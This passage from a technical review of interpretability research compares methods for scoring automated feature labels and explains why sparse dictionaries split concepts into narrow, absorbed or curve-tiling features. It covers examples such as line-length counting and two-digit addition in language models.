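The label then needs a score. The common scoring methods give a judge quite different tasks, and each misses different kinds of errors.

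| Score | What the judge does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token from the label | Failures on weak activations, if the test uses mainly the strongest texts |
| Detection | Picks out the texts that activate the feature | Whether the label identifies the right token within the text |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones | Whether the label describes the context, if the token alone gives the answer |
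| Intervention | Judges whether changing the feature makes the model's text fit the label better | What activates the feature in the first place |
| Sort eval | Sees examples from two features and assigns a new text to one of them | Whether a feature has one meaning or several |
| Contrastive eval | Decides which of two near-identical sentences activates the feature | Concepts that nobody put on the test list |

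Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used detection, fuzzing and simulation to compare SAEs with skip transcoders, which add a linear path from the MLP's input to its output. For detection and fuzzing, they scored about 500 features per dictionary. They tested each feature on 50 texts that activated it, drawn from across the range of activation strengths, and 50 that did not. Simulation takes more compute, so they ran it on only 50 features. Its score is a correlation, where 1 means perfect predictions.

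| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

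Transcoders scored higher than SAEs in every comparison. The skip connection explains little of the difference, because an ordinary transcoder without one, trained on Pythia-160M, reached 78.7% on detection and 85.4% on fuzzing. The earlier blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders and SAEs about equally readable, but 50 features of each kind could easily have been too few to reveal a gap of this size. It also used an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs, while the newer study used one trained on the outputs.

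Fuzzing scores are four to six points higher than detection scores throughout the table. This gap would appear if some labels named the right token but left out the necessary context.

Ameisen and colleagues report that features from cross-layer transcoders scored better than features from per-layer transcoders on two automated measures, and that both scored clearly better than neurons. They still found human labels more reliable than automated ones, and sometimes used the automated label only as a starting point.

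### What a good score can hide

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced the sort eval and the contrastive eval, neither of which uses a label. In the sort eval, the judge sees texts that strongly activate feature A and texts that strongly activate feature B, then decides which feature a new text belongs to. If the features are clear and distinct, this should be easy.

Anthropic designed the test to measure monosemanticity, but a feature with two clear meanings can pass it. Suppose each meaning accounts for half of a feature's strongest texts, and the judge sees ten of them. The chance that all ten show the same meaning is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%, so the judge will almost always see both meanings and can match the new text to either one. The test is harder when A and B are closely related, but the version Anthropic chose for its comparisons used random pairs.

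Researchers developed the contrastive eval because a "flower" feature, for example, might fire on a description of one flower but not another, for no reason its label could explain. In the eval, a language model writes two sentences that differ only in one concept, taken from a long list that includes photosynthesis and sham elections. The researchers then find features that fire on only one of the sentences. For each feature, the judge sees other texts that activate it and has to say which of the two sentences it fires on. If those texts suggest a concept that fits both sentences equally well, the judge can only guess.

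Anthropic chose among its candidate scores by checking which ones improved as the dictionary's training loss fell. Earlier experiments had suggested that a lower loss goes with better features. But a score chosen this way can't be independent evidence that a lower loss makes features clearer.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) criticises earlier methods of scoring labels for not limiting label length. A label such as "harbours, semicolons in code or the surname Novak" may predict a feature's activations very well and get a high score because it lists the feature's unrelated meanings. A test of monosemanticity should instead identify such a feature as polysemantic.

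*FADE* (2025) combines four scores to evaluate feature labels, and warns that methods relying on a single score often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Clarity measures whether new texts that a judge writes from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness compares activations on texts that fit the label with those on other texts, and purity measures whether the feature stays inactive on texts that don't fit. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature moves the model's output towards the labelled concept.

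The best labeling method can depend on which score is used. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied FADE to Gemma-2-2B, labels derived from weights generally scored higher on clarity and responsiveness, while labels from top examples scored higher on purity. Faithfulness was low for every method. They think this is because many transcoder features have overlapping functions, so changing just one has little effect. If they are right, a name could be correct despite a low faithfulness score.

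### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a test corpus. Its 200 strongest activations are all on the word "harbour", and the other 800 are weak and scattered over unrelated words. "Harbour" occurs 220 times in the corpus. If we treat the label "harbour" as a prediction of when the feature fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{200}{220} \approx 91\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{200}{1000} = 20\%$$

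Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the label predicts. Suppose a judge uses the label to tell 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. If the activating texts come from the top of the activation range, all 50 contain "harbour", and the score is close to 100%. If they come evenly from the whole range, only 10 contain it. The judge then gets those 10 and the 50 random texts right and scores 60%, although the feature and the label are the same.

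In the 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, labels written from the texts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and accurate for those texts, but often missed what the feature responded to more weakly. Labels written from texts across the full range of activation strengths covered more, but some were too broad to be meaningful. In the 2025 comparison, labels became less accurate as activations got weaker, though accuracy dropped more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs.

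The choice of texts can decide which method looks better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran sort evals on Gemma 3 4B with ten examples per feature and 500 trials per setting. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range.

How much the weak activations matter is debatable. A feature's output is its activation times a fixed vector, so weak activations affect the model less. If the strong activations in the "harbour" example average 10 and the weak ones average 1, the label covers 2,000 of 2,800 units of activation, or 71%, even though its recall is 20%. Because small activations are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues use a similar weighting when they average the connections between features over many texts.

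This helps with averages, but an attribution graph describes one prompt. If the "harbour" feature has an activation of 1 in the graph, it is probably responding to something else, and its name is wrong for that prompt. A sensible precaution is to compare the feature's activation on the prompt with the range over which someone has checked the label.

### Addition as a test with known answers

Researchers can list every input a feature might respond to in two-digit addition, but not in ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' responses to all 10,000 sums, they found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5", but it actually detects a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9.

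If the feature fires on every such sum and on no others, an automated test would have given that label a recall of 100%, because all 200 activating sums (10 × 10 in each order) fit it. Its precision would have been only 20%, because 1,000 of the 10,000 sums end in 5 and the feature does not fire on 800 of those.

A detection test would barely notice. Of the 9,800 sums that don't activate the feature, 800 fit the label, or about 8%. With equal numbers of activating and random non-activating sums, the judge would score

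$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{9000}{9800}\right) \approx 96\%$$

This is far better than the average score for real labels. In ordinary text, where sums ending in 5 are rarer, the wrong label would score even higher. Reading more activating examples would not reveal the mistake, because all of their sums end in 5. Finding it requires testing cases that fit the label but not the true pattern, such as 12 + 13.

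Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble with features for approximate size, because the text examples did not show clearly how wide a range of numbers each one covered. In other cases they could not tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the data. They expect these problems to be much worse for subjects like refusal, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features and nobody can plot all possible requests. More generally, they say their interpretations are usually "much too coarse" to explain exactly when features fire.

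The "sum ends in 5" mistake came from looking at what followed the feature in text. Newer labelling methods do this deliberately, often with good results. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes the one used by Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. It shows the label writer the tokens that a feature promotes and those that come right after its strongest activations. An older method labelled one Gemma feature a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities", based on its promoted tokens, which were all cities.

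Another of Lin's examples is less convincing. The label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8" because an 8 followed the feature's activation in every text. But the tokens that the feature directly promotes have nothing to do with 8. The feature may help produce the 8 through later features, as the new label implies, or it may detect a situation in which an 8 tends to follow. Determining which is true would require an intervention.

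### Naming features by testing them

Several recent methods run a series of experiments instead of reading the examples once. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations for an SAE feature, test them against the feature's activations and revise them over several rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) similarly generates, refines and ranks hypotheses in a loop. Such a system could catch the addition mistake if it tested 12 + 13.

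Probe prompting starts from the concepts instead. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher would list concepts such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", write short sentences with similar structure but different content, such as "A city in Texas is Dallas", and record the token on which each feature peaks. A feature that peaks on "Dallas" in nearly every sentence is named "Dallas". One that peaks on "is" whenever "Austin" comes next is probably a "say Austin" feature. Features that behave alike then form a supernode, without anyone reading through their examples.

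This makes the grouping less subjective, but it tests only the concepts on the list. Probes about basketball players would not have revealed that one of the "Michael Jordan" features responds more strongly to "synergy".

Starting from a concept can also lead to a feature that detects the concept well in a test set but is about something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each phrase, they picked the transcoder feature that best separated texts containing it from near misses. The average AUC was at least 0.96 in each layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but in about a quarter of cases, the feature's strongest example in ordinary text did not contain the phrase.

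*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) guards against this by keeping the final test separate from the search. An AI agent receives a description of a concept and sends up to 64 texts at a time to see which features activate. It then submits one feature, which must pass both activation and steering tests on texts the agent has not seen.

Another approach is to give a feature more than one name. In 2024, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple description. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system that writes separate labels for what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output, then explains how the two are connected. In one illustration, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so a reader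 who knew only one label would not expect the other.

Anthropic also tried using Claude 3 Sonnet to explain its own features. The researchers gave it the phrase "The meaning of the word X is", inserted a feature's decoder vector at the X and let the model continue the text. For a feature that fires on "big", the output was "big". For one that fires on "sheet" in texts about spreadsheets, the output described a thin, flat piece of material such as paper, which fits the word but not the spreadsheet context. The method could not explain a feature that fires on "of" in phrases about colours, although the usual automated label, a list of words like "shade" and "hue", was roughly right.

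### Mixed features and features without a short name

A feature can score poorly because it mixes unrelated concepts, or because it has one consistent meaning that is hard to see or to put into a few words. Vision models provide good examples of the second case, because people can look at the images directly.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues annotated about 6,600 SAE features by hand, 200 per layer, in three image models. These models cut an image into square patches, much as a language model cuts text into tokens. Many features in the early layers seemed uninterpretable until the display showed the exact patch that activated them. One feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up well with the patch grid, so it does not respond to a corner split between patches. Testing the label "corner" on whole images would therefore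 produce failures that looked random. Similarly, the rhyme features in Qwen-3 look like arbitrary word fragments until one notices that the fragments share a sound.

The researchers also rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which they were looking at, and 16 people from outside the field did the same. Both groups found features clearer than neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers, where Kim and colleagues often found features for abstract concepts, such as the space between two objects or vanishing points. These features are coherent but take effort to recognise, and a hurried rater could easily mistake them for mixtures.

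Language models have such features too. Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on words from many different subjects, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues saw no general pattern in its activations. They then traced which earlier tokens contributed through attention and hid the rest of the text. This left explicit mentions of the thing in question, or words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter". The feature seems to respond to things that the text has already introduced or treats as known. Most labelling methods highlight the active word, which draws attention to the irrelevant subject matter.

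The same researchers grouped each feature's activating texts by the earlier features and attention heads that caused the activation. Features had 1.05 groups on average in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. The researchers describe layer 7 as clearly polysemantic, but the counts are better evidence of how many routes lead to a feature than of how many meanings it has. The texts for feature 619, for example, fall into several groups even though they appear to share one meaning that the model reaches by different routes.

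The best way to tell the two situations apart is to look for a rule that predicts new cases. If feature 619 responds to things the text has already introduced, it should also fire on "the latter" in an article on a subject none of the examples covered. If we know only that a feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "synergy", we can't guess a third word. The rule doesn't have to be exact. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that promotes what they call "simple numbers", including small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. No formula gives that list, but most people could guess that 500 belongs on it and 487 does not.

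A rule that keeps correctly predicting when a feature activates is good evidence that the feature is coherent, but failing to find such a rule does not prove that the feature is mixed. The next step for the feature that responds both to odd years and to phrases like "pros and cons" would be to test it on other kinds of opposites.

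## Why does one concept come out as many narrow features?

A label such as "say 'during'" suggests a feature that is active whenever the model is about to write that word. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such a feature in their CLT, using twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger CLTs seemed even less general.

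Each narrow feature may still be clear. For example, one might respond when "during" is about to introduce a war, and another when it is about to introduce a meeting. But a researcher who wants to know when the model writes "during" has to find all of these features, and has no list to check against.

This is feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a split where the inputs that activate the broad feature are roughly the union of the inputs that activate the narrow ones, and the narrow sets hardly overlap. If a split fits this definition, someone who has all the narrow features can combine them to recover the concept.

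*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the concept "starts with L" was split between two features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". To count such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a few features. They counted a split if allowing one more feature raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

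### Why training favours narrow features

Suppose "during" occurs in four kinds of text. A dictionary could have one "say 'during'" feature and four features for the kinds of text, so that two features are active whenever the word comes next. Or it could replace the "say 'during'" feature with four combined features, such as "say 'during' in a text about war", and keep the four text features for other words. Then only one feature has to be active before "during", but the dictionary needs eight features instead of five. A larger dictionary has room for the extra features, which would explain why the features in larger CLTs were less general.

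The sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, works out when one shared feature costs less than several specific ones. Take a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear, and suppose that $k$ of them are present at once. Using a separate feature for each costs $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active feature. A single "fruit" feature costs only $\lambda$, but it loses whatever distinguishes the fruits. If each fruit's distinctive part has length $\alpha$ and these parts are perpendicular, the squared error is $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

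$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The penalty must exceed $2\alpha^2$ for two fruits, but only about $\alpha^2$ for many. When just one fruit is present, no penalty is high enough to favour the general feature, because both options use one feature and the specific one is more accurate. The "during" example is like the one-fruit case, since a given "during" usually has only one context. Training will therefore favour narrow features for as long as the dictionary has room.

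### Absorption

Splitting does more damage when one concept always comes with another. Every occurrence of the word "short", for example, is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty then favours a general feature with gaps in it, which they call feature absorption. (Zhang uses the same word for the collapse of several concepts into one shared feature.)

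Suppose a parent concept $p$ occurs on 10% of tokens and a child concept $c$ occurs on 2%, always together with $p$. The model represents them as perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary can give each concept its own feature, or it can have one feature that is active when $p$ and $c$ occur together and another that is active only when $p$ occurs without $c$.

| Concepts present | Share of tokens | Active with separate features | Active with a merged feature |
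|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ only | 8% | "p" | "p" |
| $p$ and $c$ | 2% | "p" and "c" | "p and c" |
| neither | 90% | none | none |
| **Average number active** | | **0.12** | **0.10** |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so the reconstruction loss doesn't distinguish between them. The sparsity penalty favours the merged version.

The result is similar if the penalty depends on the size of the activations. The merged feature has to write $p + c$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. With decoder vectors of length 1, its activation is therefore $\sqrt{2}$, and the average cost is

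$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.108$$

compared with 0.12 for separate features. The tanh penalty that Anthropic used for its CLTs falls between these two cases, so it also favours merging.

To stay silent when $c$ is present, the "p" feature only has to read the direction $p - c$. Its input is 1 when $p$ occurs alone and $1 - 1 = 0$ when both occur. Training can reach this arrangement gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a "p" feature that reads $p - \delta c$ and a child feature that writes $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, while the average total activation is

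$$0.02\,(2 - \delta) + 0.08$$

This falls steadily from 0.12 to 0.10 as $\delta$ rises, so each small step towards full absorption lowers the loss.

An experiment with four artificial concepts and an SAE that had exactly four features confirmed this. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing wherever the child was present. The same happened in an SAE that directly limits the number of active features instead of penalising the size of their activations.

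When the parent's strength varied, absorption was only partial. The parent's feature activated at 1 when the parent was alone and at 0.22 when the child was also present. That second activation fell to 0.12 when the parent was slightly weaker and to 0 when it was much weaker. The merged feature can only add the two concepts in a fixed ratio, so the parent's feature makes up the difference. Some weak activations that look like noise could be such corrections.

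In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, feature 1085 fires, which responds to variants of "short". Its decoder vector points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as that of feature 6510, but its activation is about five times as large, so the two features add similar amounts of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

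Setting feature 1085 to zero made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model uses the information that "short" starts with S, but a reader who looked only at feature 6510 would conclude that it was missing.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only when the general feature is completely silent and a single other feature clearly takes its place. They tested only SAEs, on one spelling task, so the rates may differ in CLTs. But the same merger lowers a CLT's sparsity penalty, and Ameisen and colleagues list absorption as a limitation of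 their method, giving the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

Nobody would guess that name from the feature's activating examples, which would all be American cities. To find the two missing cities, a researcher would have to test the feature on cities where it ought to fire, ideally all of them.

### Cutting a curve into pieces

The concepts so far have been either present or absent, but others, such as the day of the week, temperature or year, can take many values. Models often represent these values along a curve, with similar values close together. A single feature can only write along one direction, so a dictionary needs several features to represent a curve.

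Take values spread around a circle of radius 1. Four features pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly, but most points need two of them at once. The dictionary could instead have $n$ evenly spaced features, each with a threshold high enough that it fires only on its own arc. Then one feature is active at a time, and the average squared error is

$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

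This gives an error of 0.18 with 4 features, 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24. With 24 features, the dictionary uses almost one fewer active feature per token in exchange for a very small error, which is worthwhile even under a light sparsity penalty. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that SAEs trained on such a circle can slightly reduce their loss by tiling it with features that each cover one stretch. The paper warns that SAEs may do this instead of learning rarer features.

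In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features represents the whole curve, like the four directions on the circle. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, and few fire together. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping features represent the curve together and no small group is enough.

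One paper trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied how well they represented concepts such as days, colours and years. For each concept, it selected the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the concept's curve they explained. On average, the explained share kept rising well past the number of features needed to capture the concept compactly, so the paper classifies the SAEs as diluted.

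Most of the SAEs had some features for calendar years that fire on a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. Some of the features in Goodfire's greater-than study look like the same kind of pieces, including one that responds mostly to years ending in 1. Such a feature seems arbitrary alone in a graph, but it makes more sense as part of a set that covers all the years.

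### Counting the characters in a line

The clearest example of a curve in a production model comes from text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. To predict a line break, a model has to compute the current line's length, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a crosscoder, a related kind of dictionary whose features span several layers.

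They found ten features for the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three of the features are active at a time.

The researchers then computed the model's average activation for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' own directions. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took a 42-character line and changed the activations in only those six dimensions to match a different count. This changed whether the model started a new line.

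The model also uses this curve to detect when a line is nearly full. It represents the line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each character count aligns with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. One rotation works for every line width, but a feature-based description needs a separate connection for each matching pair, such as "35 to 50 characters so far" with "the previous line had 40 to 60". Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

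But the researchers would probably not have found the curve without the features. They had first tried to train probes (simple classifiers that read a quantity from the activations) and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represents line width and character count separately. The features were also confusing at first, because dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines. Their differences became clear only when the researchers ran them on text with known line widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extends this work to open models and compares position features with their automatic descriptions to show where the descriptions fail.

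### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers have described both a curve and a set of narrow features for addition, but in different models. Ameisen and colleagues built a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to activate a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

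Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the path for the last digit. Reversing the "6 + 9" features made the model spread its answer over a range of about five numbers.

They call "6 + 9" a lookup-table feature, because it handles one entry of an addition table. Such a narrow feature may look like a product of the sparsity penalty, but there is another reason for it. As with the feature first labelled "sum ends in 5", a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot detect their sum in general. The proof starts from the form of its input:

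$$h(x, y) = b + u(x) + v(y)$$

For any four numbers, it follows that

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

because both sides contain the same contributions. Now suppose that the feature fires on $x + y$ and on $z + w$, so both terms on the left exceed its threshold $\theta$. The right side must then be greater than $2\theta$, and at least one of its terms must exceed $\theta$. The feature therefore also fires on $x + w$ or on $z + y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

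Since no feature can detect a sum such as 5 in one step, something has to come between the digits and the sum.

A lookup-table feature for addition can detect when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. If each of those digits contributes 1, every other digit contributes 0, and the threshold is 1.5, the feature fires only when both are present. It can't cover 7 + 8 as well, because it would then also fire on 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. The table therefore needs many narrow features. A feature in a later layer can take input from the features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs, and respond to any sum that ends in 5.

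### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that each model represents a number $a$ as a combination of nine quantities, $a$ itself and a sine and cosine for each of four periods:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

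A line combined with a circle gives a helix, and here several circles share one line. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the activation for the correct number. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34 at the best layer. A version of the activation rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by 7.21, and a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix from the residual stream reduced the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

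According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. Attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The rotation could use identities such as

$$\cos(a + b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but the researchers couldn't isolate this computation in the model. They know what goes into the step and what comes out, but not how the model carries it out.

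The helix may not be the whole representation either. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the standard summary did better than the helix.

### Broken geometry or real steps?

The 2025 review of circuit research by Lindsey and colleagues uses the helix as its example of a structure that transcoders break into many narrow features. If that is right, the lookup-table features are fragments of something simpler. They could instead be real steps, seen in more detail.

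For line breaks, the ten features and the curve both seem to be correct descriptions, and they carry nearly the same information. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways, whereas larger dictionaries would be expected to cut it more finely if the pieces were arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting, with three features that cover the same range of counts but respond differently to the line width. The curve is still the simpler description, because one rotation explains what otherwise takes many separate connections.

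There is also evidence that the curve matters to the computation. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small model as it learns to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the dimensions that later hold the character count has no effect. As the curve forms, the model's predictions become accurate, and removing those dimensions harms them more and more.

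Addition is harder to judge. The strongest evidence for the helix concerns how models represent the two numbers, while the lookup-table features describe how a model combines them, the step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain. A model could well use both. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show "essentially high- and low-precision versions" of the clock method, but some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a periodic description. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect some of their less important, roughly periodic features are artifacts.

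The parallelogram constraint proves that there has to be an intermediate step, but not that this step is a lookup table with entries like "6 + 9". Units whose activity rises and falls periodically with the two numbers would also satisfy the constraint, and could produce the same sum when combined. The successful interventions on "6 + 9" show that the feature's direction affects the model's output, but not that the model handles this pair of digits as a separate case.

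The constraint also depends on the type of MLP. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it applies to the neurons of their models as well as to CLT features, so the models need an intermediate step too. But Llama-3.1-8B has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two functions of its input. Let $s$ be the sum of the two numbers. The product

$$(s - 4.5)(5.5 - s)$$

is positive for $s = 5$ and negative for every other whole number. If a model represented the size of its numbers precisely enough, a single gated neuron could detect "the sum is 5", while a standard transcoder would still need several features. In that case, the lookup table would come from the transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that gating is also the reason why the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in their other two models.

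Comparing the two methods on one model would be more informative. Researchers could move a number along the helix, for example from 36 to 37, and check whether the active lookup-table features change from "6 + 9" to "7 + 9" and whether the answer changes too. If the answer still changed to match the new number when the lookup-table features were held fixed, those features would probably not be steps the model uses to compute the answer.

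### Grouping features by hand

Anthropic's researchers most often remedy this by grouping features into supernodes. They look for features that promote one another and push later features in the same direction. For the "during" prompts, they could group whichever "during" features were active into one supernode.

Grouping features makes a graph readable, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a lot of work and probably loses information. In the addition graph, for example, one box contains features for approximate size that differ in precision. A box's label also doesn't show which features are inside. Two graphs may both contain a "say 'during'" box but share no features, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also works on another.

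The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Bhalla and colleagues explain that decoder vectors may be a poor guide because two features that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They instead measure which features fire together or exclude each other more than their individual firing rates would predict. Both patterns can indicate a shared curve, because features for neighbouring parts overlap and features for distant parts are never active at once.

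This method recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, about measurement error and uncertainty in science. They still describe grouping features after training as a workaround, because features that belong to more than one concept make the pattern less clear.

### Smaller and nested dictionaries

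A smaller dictionary has less room for narrow features, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter Gemma-2-2B named for a token by turning off the feature for the true letter and turning on the feature for a different letter. This worked better in SAEs with about 16,000 features than in those with 65,000, but it changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others.

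Changing an SAE's sparsity trades one kind of error for another. First-letter features in the sparsest SAEs were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, while those in the least sparse SAEs missed fewer cases but fired on many wrong ones. The best setting also differed between letters, and no SAE feature did as well as an ordinary linear classifier. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size and sparsity will not solve the problem.

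For CLTs, a smaller dictionary also captures less of the model's computation. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better and scored higher on both of Anthropic's automated measures of interpretability. The higher interpretability scores are compatible with the "during" result, because a feature that fires in only one kind of context can be easy to recognise from its examples, and neither measure tests whether it covers the whole concept.

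Matryoshka dictionaries are designed to keep general and specific features together. The first part of the dictionary, called the inner dictionary, has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and then the larger dictionary does so with more features. The earlier example shows how this could prevent absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "p" feature. If that feature fires whenever $p$ occurs, the inner dictionary misses only $c$, which occurs on 2% of tokens, and the average squared error is 0.02. If the feature doesn't fire when $c$ occurs, the inner dictionary misses both concepts on those tokens, and the error is 0.04.

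Absorption now adds 0.02 to the reconstruction loss and saves 0.02 active features per token. It lowers the total loss only if the penalty per active feature is greater than 1, whereas in an ordinary dictionary any penalty is enough. This protection depends on the general concept being in the inner dictionary, so it does not cover a parent and child that are both in the outer part.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest Matryoshka dictionaries as a possible remedy but did not train any for their CLTs. They also mention a method that trains a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, this method splits an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

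Nesting is less clearly useful for curves. Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found that on average they did not capture curves compactly. That average doesn't show whether Matryoshka SAEs did better than the others.

### Features with more than one dimension

A more direct remedy for broken curves is to let one feature have several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from June 2026, introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which groups directions into blocks and applies the sparsity limit to whole blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the underlying assumption as

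$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of numbers giving the position within the block, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. In the version this paper studies, only the blocks with the largest activations stay active.

One block with two directions reconstructs every point on the circle exactly and counts as one active unit, so dividing the circle into 24 pieces no longer reduces the number of active units. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same for a helix. A single block with three coordinates can reconstruct the helix, while an SAE divides it into short arcs.

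The researcher has to choose the block size, and different concepts may need different sizes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks the dimensions a block does not need. It also proves that, under its assumptions, a wide enough block can hold an entire multi-dimensional concept and that training to the optimum recovers the right subspace.

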